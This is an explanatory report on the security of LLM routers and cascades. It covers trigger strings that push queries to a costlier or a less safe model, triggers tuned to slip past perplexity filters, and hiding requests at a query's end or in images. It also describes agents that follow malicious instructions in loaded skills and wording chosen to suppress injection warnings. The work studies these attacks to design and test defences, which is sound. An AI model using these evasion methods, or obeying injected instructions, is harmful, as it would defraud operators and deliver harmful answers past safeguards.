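Their main data again cover the 44 models and 393 harmful requests from their comparison of model pairs, and come from HELM Safety, a public set of results. The requests fall into seven categories. An answer counts as harmful if either of two automated judges flagged it. Their router predicts from a request's text how likely each model is to give a harmful answer, and picks the model with the lowest risk. To imitate unfamiliar requests, they trained the router on some categories and tested it on others. They did this for the full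 pool of models and for many smaller random pools. The table gives the average share of harmful answers.

| Models in the pool | Best single model, chosen from the test results | Best single model, chosen from the training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router makes the product less safe at every pool size when compared with the first column, but slightly safer when compared with the second. The 0.0% is the "false floor" of the paper's title. In each of the five test rounds, at least one of the 44 models happened to give no harmful answers, but it wasn't the same model every time. The safest model overall still answered 3.3% of all the requests harmfully. Even a perfect router couldn't beat a comparison that picks the safest model for each round in hindsight.

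The gap depends on how familiar the requests are. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the same requests at random, so that every category appeared in training, choosing the model in advance lost 0.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 4.5 to 11.3 points for unfamiliar categories. The router's predictions scored 0.86, up from 0.65 on unfamiliar categories, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the random split, the router beat even the model chosen in hindsight, by 1.5 to 3.6 points.

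A vendor that tests its safety router on a random sample of its own data will therefore get the flattering result. The result for unfamiliar categories is a better guide to how the router will perform under attack, because an attacker can choose a kind of request that was absent from its training data. Neither split included attempts to fool the router, so it could do worse against a real attack.

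The small advantage in the last column of the table also owes little to routing. The router's score for model i on request x is a blend,

s_i(x) = λ·p_i(x) + (1 − λ)·p̄_i,

where p_i(x) is the predicted risk for this request and p̄_i is the model's average predicted risk over all requests. With λ = 1, the router decides each request separately. With λ = 0, it always picks the model with the lowest average risk. When Bhatti and Vaddina tuned λ on the training data, the tuning chose 0 in every round for pools of 3, 5 and 44 models, and in four of five rounds for pools of 2. In 82% to 91% of their comparisons, the tuned router sent every unfamiliar request to the same model that the operator would have picked anyway. The gain came mostly from picking a slightly better single model.

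These sizes are specific to one dataset and shouldn't be carried over to other products. With the full pool, the loss from choosing in advance was 11.3 points under the combined judges but 1.2 points under the GPT judge alone. Copyright alone accounts for 100 of the 393 requests, and without it, the extra loss that unfamiliar categories add for pairs of models falls from 4.1 points to 1.1. Of the seven safety datasets Bhatti and Vaddina checked, three met their preset criterion, and only the HELM data showed a large effect. They also found that choosing the comparison model in hindsight did no harm on the full pool of LLMRouterBench, a general routing benchmark. The method of holding out whole categories and fixing the comparison model first still applies to any safety router.

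### Requests that become dangerous after routing

A router that reads only the user's request can't detect a danger that arrives later. In AgentDojo, a test of AI agents that use tools, the user's request is harmless and the attack is an instruction hidden in the data that a tool returns. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that a perfect router choosing a model before the task began would reduce harm by at most two percentage points. One reason is that the best configuration already had a harm rate of only 0.2%, so the result is weak evidence about pools in which every model is vulnerable in a different way.

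An alternative is to watch whether the agent notices the attack, and to hand the task to a fallback model if it doesn't. Bhatti and Vaddina examined this with recorded runs in which agents loaded "skills" (packages of instructions) containing malicious text. Without a defence, agents did harm in 0.4% of the runs where they remarked on the malicious text and in 63% of the runs where they didn't. One automated judge labeled both the remark and the harm, which may exaggerate the difference, but the lack of a remark still looks like a strong warning sign.

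An attacker can make a model remark on malicious text less often by choosing the wording. For each model, Bhatti and Vaddina picked the wording it remarked on least among three to six published versions of the attack, then tested that choice on other runs. The share of runs in which GPT-5.4 remarked on the malicious text fell from 22.6% to 3.0%. The share didn't change for the other four models, because they already remarked on the ordinary version as rarely as on any other.

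They then combined the recorded runs to estimate what a complete system would do. Because most models seldom gave a warning, the system handed 94% to 98% of tasks to the fallback and was about as safe as the fallback itself. The attack that suppressed GPT-5.4's warnings lowered the system's harm by 4.9 to 10.6 points, because it sent more tasks to a fallback, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that resisted nearly all of the wordings. Without that model among the fallbacks, the same attack raised harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points. The estimate assumes that the system can read the warning before the agent acts, and nobody ran such a system live. It still shows that the same drop in detection can make a product safer or more dangerous depending on its fallback, so a detection rate can't certify that such a product is safe.

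### What an outside assessor should ask for

The assessor should ask for the jailbreak success rate of every model that can answer a user, measured on the same prompts with the same judge. The list has to include the models that take over at usage limits, the fallback for flagged requests and each reasoning mode, with the version and date of each. The assessor should also ask which safeguards still apply when the router changes the model, because a filter that covers only the most capable model doesn't protect requests sent to the others.

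The developer should also run the same prompts through the product with routing on, allow several attempts per request, and report which model answered each attempt and whether the answer was harmful. An assessor can then apply the mixture formula to see whether the router's choices increase or reduce the risk.

For a product that routes on risk, the evidence should include the share of harmful requests that the flag misses, measured on categories not used to build it and on wording chosen to evade it. The developer should also report false alarms on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It should compare the routed product with each model in the pool on its own, and choose the comparison model before looking at the test results. Bhatti and Vaddina found 13 cascades that did slightly less harm than a baseline with the same planned budget, without making the agents less useful. In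 12 of them, the advantage came from the cheap model itself, not from passing hard cases to a better one. An operator in that position could use the cheap model alone and would not need to defend a router.

A test needs enough prompts to detect the differences that matter. A tester needs about 900 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of telling a jailbreak success rate of 4.3% from one of 7.4%, the two rates for non-violent crime in the GPT-5 Instant table. A few dozen prompts would reveal only very large differences. The developer should repeat the measurements whenever it changes a model, the router or the threshold. An assessor should reject results for any version that users no longer get.

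## Filtering manipulated queries before they reach the router

An operator can put a filter in front of the router to stop queries that seem to contain a trigger. The filter runs on every query, including the easy ones that the router should send to the cheaper model. As Shafran and colleagues point out, a filter that costs about as much per query as the strong model defeats the purpose of routing.

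The practical limit is usually much lower. Compared with sending everything to the strong model, routing saves

(1 − ε) × (c_s − c_w)

per query, where ε is the strong-model share and c_s and c_w are the average costs of a strong and a weak answer. With the earlier example prices of 12 cents and 1 cent, and ε = 10%, routing saves 9.9 cents. A filter that costs as much as the weak model uses up a tenth of that. If the strong model costs only 3 cents and half of the queries need it, routing saves 1 cent, and the same filter uses up all of it.

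### Filtering by perplexity

The triggers found by searching on a router's scores look like gibberish, so a filter can look for improbable text. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ)),

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of n tokens after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 55 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 55 equally likely ones. Shafran and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which keeps the filter cheap. The operator measures the perplexity of trusted queries, sets a threshold above most of them, and flags anything higher.

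On GSM8K, the filter worked well at first. With a threshold of 55, it flagged 97% of the maths problems that carried a trigger for the similarity-weighted ranking router and 3% of the unmodified ones.

Shafran and colleagues then changed the search. In each round, it now kept the candidate trigger c with the highest value of

S(c‖q) − α × |PPL(c) − ρ|,

where S is the router's score, ρ is the average perplexity of 100 ordinary GSM8K problems, and α = 0.01 sets how much perplexity counts. The search therefore favoured triggers about as improbable as an ordinary maths problem. At the same threshold of 55, the filter caught none of them.

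That zero comes from one randomly chosen trigger. Over ten triggers, Shafran and colleagues report the chance that a triggered query has a higher perplexity than an ordinary one, where 50% means the filter is guessing. It was 66% to 71% on GSM8K, depending on the router, and 50% to 55% on MT-Bench and MMLU. So the filter still worked slightly on maths problems, but hardly at all on the other two benchmarks.

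To evade a perplexity filter, an attacker needs only a rough idea of how improbable ordinary queries are. An attacker who minimizes perplexity may make the trigger more predictable than normal text, so an operator who uses such a filter should set a lower limit as well as an upper one.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Triggers that evade the filter move fewer queries to the stronger model. The table shows the upgrade rates in percent for the original triggers, then for those with normal perplexity.

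| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 100 → 100 | 90 → 59 | 98 → 70 |
| Matrix factorization | 100 → 98 | 78 → 74 | 100 → 98 |
| BERT classifier | 100 → 98 | 100 → 66 | 100 → 88 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 73 → 51 | 95 → 89 | 94 → 81 |

The average fell from 94% to 81%. The matrix factorization router remained almost as exposed as before, while similarity-weighted ranking and the BERT classifier gained some protection on MMLU. For similarity-weighted ranking, the 59% is only ten points above what random strings achieved without any search. It would still raise the strong-model share on MMLU from 43% to about 77%, which would hardly deter an attacker who wants to run up the bill.

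The loss could also be smaller than these figures suggest. Shafran and colleagues tried only one value of α and write that a better choice might recover some of the loss. The earlier tests also showed that triggers longer than ten tokens work better.

### Mixed traffic and readable triggers

A perplexity threshold of 55 suits a product that answers only maths problems. Zhang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 26.5 for unmodified MMLU questions, 38.6 for GSM8K and 49.2 for MT-Bench. If their measurements are comparable, this threshold would flag many ordinary chat questions.

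They set their own threshold at 223.59, which they describe as the highest perplexity among the ordinary queries in their data. They report accuracy and F1-score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) on test sets in which half the queries carried a trigger. Those two scores are enough to calculate how many triggers the filter caught and how many ordinary queries it flagged.

| Test queries | Search triggers caught | Gradient triggers caught | Readable triggers caught | Ordinary queries flagged |
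|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' questions | 63% | 88% | 0% | 14% |
| MT-Bench | 36% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 5% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| MMLU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 14% shows that the threshold can't be the highest perplexity among all of their ordinary queries, and that real users write a lot of odd text. An operator with varied traffic has to choose between a high threshold that misses most triggers on exam questions and a low one that flags many customers' queries. The text filters that Sun and colleagues tried on cascades had the same problem.

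Readable triggers get past a perplexity filter at any usable threshold. They raised the average perplexity of MT-Bench questions only from 49.2 to 51.7.

### Filtering with a language model

A language model could judge whether a query looks natural. Shafran and colleagues didn't test this defense. They consider it too expensive because it adds a model call to every query, and they note that attackers can also optimize triggers to look natural to a language model. Cost is less of a problem with a small model that answers in one word, because output tokens usually cost more than input tokens.

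Zhang and colleagues tested two small safety classifiers from Meta, neither built for this purpose. Prompt-Guard-86M, which looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions, caught more than 87% of the triggered queries but also flagged nearly every ordinary one. After filtering, at most 11% of the attacks succeeded, but hardly any customers would have got an answer. Any report on a filter should therefore give its false alarm rate alongside the attack's success rate.

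Llama-Guard-3-1B, which detects unsafe content, flagged about half of all queries, with or without a trigger. The figures imply it flagged at least a third of the unmodified GSM8K problems. These are grade-school maths problems with no unsafe content, so the set-up may have been faulty, and beating this baseline is weak evidence that a new filter works.

### Rewriting or garbling the router's copy

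A language model could paraphrase the query instead of judging it, which would probably remove gibberish strings. Shafran and colleagues object to the cost of another model call and the risk that new wording makes the answer worse. An operator could avoid that risk by giving the paraphrase only to the router and sending the original query to the answering model. However, readable triggers might survive paraphrasing, and nobody appears to have measured upgrade rates after it.

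Paraphrasing can also change which model an ordinary query goes to. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) warns that a router can be stable under spelling noise but unstable when a question is reworded, and proposes measuring each kind of change separately. Before using this defence, a team should paraphrase a sample of unmodified queries, count how many go to a different model, and recalibrate the threshold on the paraphrased text.

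Garbling the router's copy of the query takes less computation. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) added typing errors to up to 30% of the letters in its test queries. At 30%, routing accuracy fell by 1.43 points for a router built on text patterns and by 0.96 to 1.16 points for routers that use sentence embeddings. This suggests that some routers can tolerate a garbled copy, but the test included no triggers, so it doesn't show whether garbling disables them.

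Tang and colleagues ran the closest test with triggers. They inserted spaces into the suffixes made by R2A, their attack on routers that reveal only routing decisions. The table shows the share of queries that went to a strong model.

| Router and questions | No attack | R2A | R2A with spaces inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier, MT-Bench-101 | 60% | 93% | 95% |
| BERT classifier, Arena-Hard | 55% | 84% | 81% |
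| GraphRouter, MT-Bench-101 | 46% | 73% | 71% |
| GraphRouter, Arena-Hard | 67% | 83% | 73% |

In three of the four rows, the spaces changed the share by three points or less. In the last row, they removed 10 of the 16 points the attack had added, more than the "slight decrease" that Tang and colleagues describe. They also tested RouterDC, but it sent at least 97% of these questions to its strong models even without an attack, so that result is uninformative. The test made defence easier than it would normally be, because a defender wouldn't usually know which part of a query is the suffix. Tang and colleagues tried no other defence, and this test is weak evidence about heavier garbling.

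### How RerouteGuard works

Zhang and colleagues built RerouteGuard, a filter designed for this attack. It uses their observation that queries with triggers form a cluster inside one of the routers, and it learns by comparing queries in pairs:

1. Collect ordinary questions that all four RouteLLM routers scored in the lower half, which gives 11,557 simple questions.
2. Make 50 triggers with each of three methods (the search on scores, the gradient attack and the readable triggers), and put a randomly chosen trigger in front of a copy of each question.
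3. Form pairs of the same kind (two ordinary queries or two triggered ones) and mixed pairs (one of each). In about half of the mixed pairs, the triggered query is a copy of the ordinary one, so the trigger is the only difference.
4. Train a small text encoder, XLM-RoBERTa-base, with a classifier on top, to tell whether a pair is mixed. A second training objective, called contrastive learning, pulls the embeddings of queries of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart.
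5. In use, compare each new query with four ordinary questions from the training data. Block it if at least three of the four comparisons come out as mixed.

RerouteGuard's accuracy was 99% or 100% for every combination of attack method and test set, and no attack succeeded on any of the four routers. It took 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 0.04 seconds for the fastest router, so it meets the overhead constraint.

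Judging queries in pairs was essential. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of model to judge single queries, it did almost as well on chat questions but flagged more than 85% of the ordinary MMLU and GSM8K questions. A company that trains a single-query filter on its chat logs could easily block most of its customers' maths problems, and testing on chat alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

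Zhang and colleagues report an average false-alarm rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. Their detection results imply a rate of at most 1%, because accuracy rounds to 100% on a test set in which half the queries were manipulated. On a separate set of 11,421 hard questions, which scored in the top half on all four routers, accuracy was 96%. If those questions were all ordinary, as the description suggests, the filter wrongly blocked about 4% of them. False alarms would then be more common among the queries that most need the strong model.

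### Unseen triggers and informed attackers

The test used triggers that the filter hadn't seen. For each method, 30 triggers went into training, 10 into validation and 10 into testing. But the test triggers came from the same three methods, so the result doesn't show how RerouteGuard would handle a new kind of attack. Bhatti and Vaddina keep whole attack families out of training in their own evaluations. The same approach here would mean training on two of the methods and testing on the third. Leaving out the readable triggers would probably be the hardest case, because the other two methods produce gibberish.

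Zhang and colleagues report no tests on R2A's suffixes, on triggers with normal perplexity or on triggers placed after the query. The last gap may matter most, because every trigger in training stood at the front and the encoder reads at most 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. If the router reads more, an attacker could hide the trigger at the end of a long query. Shafran and colleagues found that triggers at the end worked about as well as those at the front on two of their three benchmarks, so a tester should try that placement first.

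Zhang and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew about the filter. One searched for triggers using the router's score minus half of RerouteGuard's estimated probability of an attack. None of its triggers got through. The other had the filter's parameters and used gradients from both the filter and the router. It succeeded on 26% to 32% of queries, depending on the router, compared with 86% to 99% without the filter. That is a large reduction, but a trigger that works three times in ten is still useful to an attacker who can resend the query.

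The 0% result is less reassuring than it looks because the first attacker ran the filter on the trigger alone, while in use the filter sees the trigger and the query together. Zhang and colleagues also report results for only one penalty weight. A stronger test would run the search on real queries, discard every candidate the filter flags, and keep the highest-scoring one that remains.

The test excluded the readable triggers because the method that generates them uses no feedback. A real attacker gets feedback, since a blocked query looks different from an answered one. The attacker could have a language model write a hundred prefixes, then keep the ones that get through. A company can test its own filter the same way in an afternoon.

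RerouteGuard's results come from its developers, and Promptfoo records no independent reproduction.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate filter, like the safety router's flag described earlier, produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a product receives a million queries and 1,000 of them are hostile. A filter that catches 99% of attacks flags 990 hostile queries. With a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, it also flags 24,975 of the 999,000 ordinary ones. Fewer than 4% of the flagged queries are hostile, and at a false-alarm rate of 4%, only 2.4% are.

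About half of the flags would be right if the false-alarm rate were 0.1%. If a filter flags none of n ordinary queries, we can be 95% confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n, so confirming a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 ordinary queries without a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues used 100 ordinary questions each from MMLU and GSM8K and 72 from MT-Bench, too few to rule out rates of about 3% on the first two or 4% on MT-Bench.

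The filter also has to be worth its cost. If a weak answer costs 1 cent and a strong one costs 12 cents, each successful upgrade costs the operator an extra 11 cents, so the 1,000 hostile queries add at most $110. Saving $110 doesn't justify refusing 25,000 ordinary queries. Even with no false alarms, the filter saves money only if it costs less than about 0.011 cents per query.

The same filter's flags are more often right when attacks are more common. If 10% of queries were hostile, about 81% of its flags would be right. When an attacker uses a trigger on every query, all of that account's queries are hostile, so counting flags per account gives much better evidence than any one flag, as long as the attacker doesn't keep opening new accounts.

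### What to do with a flagged query

Shafran and colleagues suggest either rejecting flagged queries or sending them to the weak model. The second option gives customers an answer even after a false alarm and prevents attackers from running up the bill. But it also gives attackers a reliable way to force a downgrade, since any text that the filter recognizes now sends the query to the weak model.

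Most published downgrade attacks are much weaker than that. On the router built from a fine-tuned language model, searching for downgrade triggers moved at most about 10% of the strong-routed queries to the weak model. With this response in place, an attacker could move nearly all of them by copying an ordinary upgrade trigger from a published paper, if the filter catches that trigger 99% of the time.

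This would achieve both aims of a forced downgrade, giving someone else worse answers and getting harmful requests to the model that refuses less. For the pair of models that Zhang and colleagues tested, sending every harmful prompt to Mixtral would raise the jailbreak success rate from about 43% to 76%, provided the trigger didn't interfere with the jailbreak. Neither group measured this side effect.

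Rejecting flagged queries prevents that attack, but an attacker who can insert text into other people's requests could get those requests blocked. Sending flagged queries to the strong model would help an attacker who is trying to force use of the more expensive model.

It is better to choose the model for flagged queries based on something the user can't edit, such as which product feature sent the request. A coding assistant might default to the strong model and a help page to the weak one. An attacker who adds a trigger then gets only the default model. Elbakoury and colleagues similarly warn against giving untrusted user text to a router that is allowed to relax its own rules. An operator that does send all flagged queries to the weak model should first check that it refuses harmful requests as reliably as the strong one.

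### Training the router to resist triggers

An operator could also make the router itself harder to manipulate through adversarial training, which involves adding triggers to ordinary queries, keeping the original labels, and retraining the router on the result. In contrast, the poisoning attack by Lin and colleagues changed the labels so that the trigger would control the router's choice.

Promptfoo lists adversarial training as a mitigation, along with hybrid routers and filters for nonsense text, but gives no measurements for any of them. It also describes nonsense triggers as "low-perplexity strings", although they have high perplexity.

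No published work appears to test adversarial training on a language model router. Shafran and colleagues measured six minutes per trigger for the fine-tuned language model, so making 50 triggers would take only five hours on one graphics card. The attacker can then search for new triggers on the retrained router, so the team has to repeat the cycle and judge the router by triggers found after the last round of training. Similarity-weighted ranking has nothing to retrain, but its operator could add triggered queries with correct labels to the vote data.

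The closest work is on classifiers other than routers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) studies language models used as classifiers under attack from token suffixes. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because generating the attacks requires repeated passes through the full model at every training step, and the paper proposes a method that updates far fewer parameters. The method might also work for RouteLLM's fine-tuned language model router, which is a classifier of this type, but the other three RouteLLM designs work differently.

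*Universe Routing* (2026) suggests that a trained router can resist some simple manipulation. Its 465-million-parameter router sorts questions by the kind of reasoning they need. Adding a misleading technical phrase fooled this router 4.6% of the time, compared with 90% for a baseline that relies on word counts. Kassem and colleagues had found that adding maths or coding words changed the routing of 98% of queries on the routers they tested, so a router's dependence on keywords seems to vary with how developers build it. However, *Universe Routing* tested fixed phrases, and triggers found by search would be much harder to resist.

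Combining several existing routers doesn't help. When Zhang and colleagues had the four RouteLLM routers vote on each query, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time, slightly more often than against most of the routers alone. The same triggers work on all four routers, so they tend to misroute the same queries.

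## Limiting the damage when the router is fooled

Any input filter will miss some triggers, so an operator also needs limits that still work after the router has picked the wrong model. Some limit spending, and others ensure that whichever model answers is acceptable. An operator usually needs both, because most spending limits work by sending queries to the weak model.

### What a cap per user saves

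Suppose a strong answer costs 1.00, a weak one costs 0.05, and 20% of queries normally go to the strong model. The average query costs 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. Now suppose 10% of the traffic is hostile and carries a trigger that always sends it to the strong model.

| Situation | Average cost per query | Change in the bill | Honest users' strong-model share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.240 | none | 20% |
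| Attack, no limit | 0.316 | +32% | 20% |
| Attack, each user's strong-model share capped at 40% | 0.259 | +8% | 20% |
| Attack, threshold raised to keep the overall share at 20% | 0.240 | none | 11% |

The extra cost per query is

a × (κ − ε) × (c_s − c_w),

where a is the hostile share of traffic, κ is the share of hostile queries that reach the strong model, ε is the normal strong-model share, and c_s and c_w are the two models' prices. Without a limit, κ is 1. A 40% cap lowers it to 0.4, which removes three quarters of the extra cost, and a 30% cap would leave an increase of only 4%.

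In the last row, the attack lowers answer quality instead of raising spending, as it does when an operator resets the threshold based on recent traffic. Honest users lose about 44% of the answers they would have received from the strong model.

### What honest users lose

The 8% figure holds only if no honest user reaches the cap. The router sends 20% of a typical user's queries to the strong model, so that user's chance of passing 40% by luck is about 6% over five queries, 3% over ten and less than 0.1% over fifty. The cap should therefore apply only after a few dozen queries.

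A per-user cap on the share of queries sent to the strong model hurts users with hard questions more. If 80% of a programmer's queries normally go to the strong model, a 40% cap sends half of those queries to the weaker one. An attacker who can add triggers to someone else's queries can use up that person's allowance and so force their later queries to the weaker model.

Shafran and colleagues suggest watching for users whose queries reach the strong model abnormally often and giving those users their own threshold, though they note that such users may just have unusually complex queries. If each query were routed independently, a user who normally has 20% of queries sent to the strong model would get ten strong answers in a row about once in ten million tries, while a programmer with a normal share of 80% would get them 11% of the time. A sudden change in a user's own share is therefore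 better evidence of an attack than a high share. But an attacker who knows that the alarm goes off at 40% can limit how many queries carry the trigger, stay below that level, and cost the operator as much as a capped attacker would.

The operator could also give each user a separate threshold, adjusted so that about 20% of that user's queries go to the strong model. In the example, the hostile accounts would then cost no more than other accounts, and honest users would keep 20% on average. But the programmer would also get 20%, and someone who asks only easy questions would get the strong model for a fifth of them. The router could still choose which of a user's queries go to the strong model, but it could no longer send a larger share for users who need it. Shafran and colleagues add that such a system is more complicated to build, and makes inaccurate decisions about a user until it has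 seen enough of their queries.

### Why many accounts defeat per-user limits

An attacker can avoid a limit that applies only after a few dozen queries by opening a new account before reaching that number. Shafran and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the attacker creates a new user for every query. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

Operators usually respond by making accounts harder to open, for example with a CAPTCHA or a phone number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Identity Creation* why this fails over time. An account that costs K to create and is kept for T periods costs only K/T per period, and a free tier renews its allowance every period. Suppose an account costs as much to create as two strong answers and can get ten strong answers a month. For each strong answer, the attacker pays 0.20 of its normal price in the first month, and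 less than 0.02 on average over a year. Limiting how fast people can open accounts doesn't fix this, because attackers can still accumulate any number of active accounts, only more slowly.

Maleki and colleagues propose requiring every account to use resources in every period. They say a defence has a bilinear Sybil cost if keeping s accounts active for T periods takes at least sT/A times the resources one honest user spends per period. A is the attacker's advantage from better hardware, which they put between 2 and 8 for ordinary processors. In their scheme, each account must finish a computation before a shared deadline. The computation depends on the account's key and on a random value published at the start of the period, so the attacker can't prepare it in advance or share it between accounts. Its steps must run in sequence, so parallel hardware can't speed it up. Maleki and colleagues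 measured one active account per processor core per period, compared with about 80,000 when each account only had to send a signed message.

This limits how many accounts an attacker can run at once, which matters for the blockchain networks they have in mind, but it would barely deter someone who wants cheap answers. They estimate that the processor time costs less than one cent per account per month. GPT-4 costs about 2.5 cents per thousand tokens, so ten strong answers of that length are worth about 25 cents.

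They note that a fee per period avoids the problem but requires a payment system, which most commercial products already have. The operator can then set each account's allowance so that its worst-case cost never exceeds the fee. With a fee of 30 in the example's units, an account could have 20 strong answers and 200 weak ones. An attacker could open any number of such accounts without causing a loss. But light users would no longer pay for heavy ones, as they usually do in a subscription, and 20 strong answers may be too few for an honest heavy user.

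Free accounts pay no fee, so they need a shared limit. Suppose honest newcomers send another 10% of the traffic, and the operator raises the threshold for all new accounts until the strong model answers only 40% of their combined queries. Half of the new accounts' queries are hostile, and if their triggers make them score higher than every ordinary query, they take the whole 40%. Honest newcomers then get no answers from the strong model, but established users keep their 20% share, and the bill rises 16% instead of 32%.

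### Limits on the whole bill

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists "unbounded consumption" among the main risks of language model applications. SC Media's *OWASP warns of 'unbounded consumption' risks in AI models* summarizes the entry, which includes "denial of wallet", an attack that runs up the victim's bill. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* recommends quotas, usage tiers, abuse monitoring, real-time alerts and manual approval of expensive actions. These recommendations apply to any product built on a language model, but the operator of a product that routes between models has to set these limits in money.

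Microsoft's guide to its model router, which chooses among models on the company's Foundry platform, shows why. The operator sets one limit in tokens per minute for all traffic through the router, and the guide tells operators not to set separate limits for the underlying models. A token counts the same toward that limit whether it comes from a cheap model or an expensive one. In the example, an attack that sent every query to the strong model would raise the average cost from 0.24 to 1.00 without using more tokens, if the answers stayed the same length.

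A monthly spending cap limits the loss, but it also lets the attacker degrade the service. If the cap is 10% above the normal bill and the attack raises spending by 32%, the money runs out after 25 days of a 30-day month, and everyone gets the weak model or no answer for the rest of the month. Daily caps spread the harm more evenly. Alerts on the strong model's hourly cost would give the operator time to act before the cap takes effect.

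The operator also needs to know what the bill includes. Microsoft's guide describes the router's cost as the sum of the underlying models' costs, but InfoQ (2026) reports an additional charge for the router's processing of the prompt.

Some limits can raise the bill. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that a provider's quota on the cheap model can force traffic onto a more expensive one, whatever the router recommends. An attacker could exploit this without any trigger by sending enough easy queries to exhaust that quota. The system could instead return an error when the cheap model is unavailable, and they recommend making this choice deliberately rather than accepting a default.

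Elbakoury and colleagues report load tests in which a cascade whose last model failed could still return an earlier answer that its own check had rejected. A spending cap that blocks the strong model might have the same effect, so a tester should exhaust the cap and look at what users receive.

### Routing on what the application knows

The limits above still let whoever writes the query control the router's decision. Elbakoury and colleagues argue for basing that decision instead on instructions that the application controls and on validated metadata, such as the type of task that the calling code declares, the customer's account tier and a fixed list of sensitive cases. A trigger in the user's text then has no effect on the choice of model.

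The metadata has to come from the operator's own server, because a user can edit a task-type field sent by the browser as easily as the query. Simple rules aren't necessarily trustworthy either. The rule-based routers that Elbakoury and colleagues describe use prompt length, code formatting or keywords, which a user can change even more easily than a classifier's score. Users can also choose which feature to open, so a feature that always gets the strong model needs its own quota.

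Elbakoury and colleagues estimate routing costs for a hypothetical product with two million queries a month. Sending every query to the most expensive of three models costs $30,000, routing by fixed rules costs $8,220, and routing with a classifier that reads each query costs $2,772. These figures depend on assumed traffic shares. If those shares held, an attacker who always reached the most expensive model would have to send about 20% of the traffic before the classifier cost as much as the fixed rules. On cost alone, fixed rules would therefore be a poor defence for most products.

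Measurements on real models suggest that a classifier gains less than this. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) ran 14 models twice on 294 questions covering seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. The best single model failed 29 questions that some other model answered correctly in both runs. A fixed table that assigns one model to each task type recovered 21 of the 29, and splitting the task types by language recovered two more, leaving six for a router that reads individual queries. The table Lee adopted answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69. But Lee built and scored the table on the same questions, and each task type came from a single source, so the result may not hold on other traffic.

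*The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and finds that routers tend to learn broadly what each model is good at but struggle to predict which model will answer a particular query correctly. An application that already knows the task type can supply much of that general knowledge itself.

The strongest evidence comes from *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026), which tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions. It compared each with a router that ignores the query and picks at random between two well-chosen models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, in proportions that give the same average cost. None of the commercial routers beat the random one. Microsoft's was 8.4 points less accurate than the random router in its balanced mode and 2.2 points less accurate in its quality mode. The conclusion held when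 the comparison used only models that each router had access to.

An attacker can't influence a random choice between models by changing the text of a query. They could resend a query until the strong model answered, but the strong model's share of all queries would stay at 20% and the average cost at 0.24, so an ordinary limit on the number of queries would contain the attack. Buyers can therefore use random choice as a baseline. If a vendor's router can't beat it on the buyer's own traffic, the router adds a risk of manipulation without any benefit.

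A table of task types may not be the best policy. Wang and colleagues also tested a fixed table with one model per data source. It beat random choice only at the two lowest budgets, and only when they charged each query its actual cost. When they charged each model's average cost instead, the table matched random choice or did worse. They add that such a table inherits the quirks of its training data, so if the maths questions there were hard, it sends every maths question to an expensive model. Lee didn't compare the task-type table with a random mixture of models, so part of its advantage may come simply from using several models.

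When a product has separate buttons for translation, summaries and coding, the router can use the task type. In a general chat product, the only information besides the text is who the user is and what they have paid. Such a product can realistically either let users select the strong model and charge them for it, or keep routing on the text and rely on the limits above. Charging users what each strong answer costs removes the arbitrage motive, though a middleman could still run up a customer's bill.

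### The same checks whichever model answers

A forced downgrade is most dangerous when the safeguards change along with the model. The simplest remedy is to put the input and output checks outside the router, so that every query and answer passes through them. Microsoft's model router works this way. The operator chooses one content filter that covers everything entering or leaving the router, and Microsoft tells operators not to set filters on the individual models.

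Applying the same checks to both models narrows the safety gap between them but doesn't close it. If an output filter caught 80% of harmful answers from either model in the pair that Zhang and colleagues tested, the jailbreak success rate would fall from 76% to about 15% for Mixtral and from 10.4% to about 2% for GPT-4o. The gap would shrink from 66 points to 13, but an attacker who forced the router to choose Mixtral would still be about seven times as likely to get a harmful answer. The filter may also catch a different share of each model's harmful answers, so a tester should measure that share for each model.

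The checks also have to cover every route to a model. According to Microsoft's page on default safety policies, the platform applies default filters to all models except audio ones, and operators can change the filters for each deployment. One customer reported on Microsoft's support forum that a custom filter worked in the test page but not when an agent called the same model. In the accepted answer, Varshney (2025) attributes this to how the older version of the platform applies filters in agents. Although this is a single report, operators can also use the model router as an agent's base model, so they should test that route separately.

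InfoQ reports that Microsoft's router accepts images but chooses the model from the text alone. A user could therefore hide a harmful or difficult request from the router by putting it in an image beside a bland sentence. A filter that reads only text would miss the request too.

Microsoft's settings let a tester check the filter on each model in turn. The tester can restrict the router to one model, wait up to five minutes for the change to take effect, and send a fixed set of prompts that the filter should block. The reply names the model that answered and lists the filter's results, so the tester can compare the models. The tester should also send the same prompts through the agent route and through whatever route takes over when a user reaches a limit.

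### An entry standard for the pool

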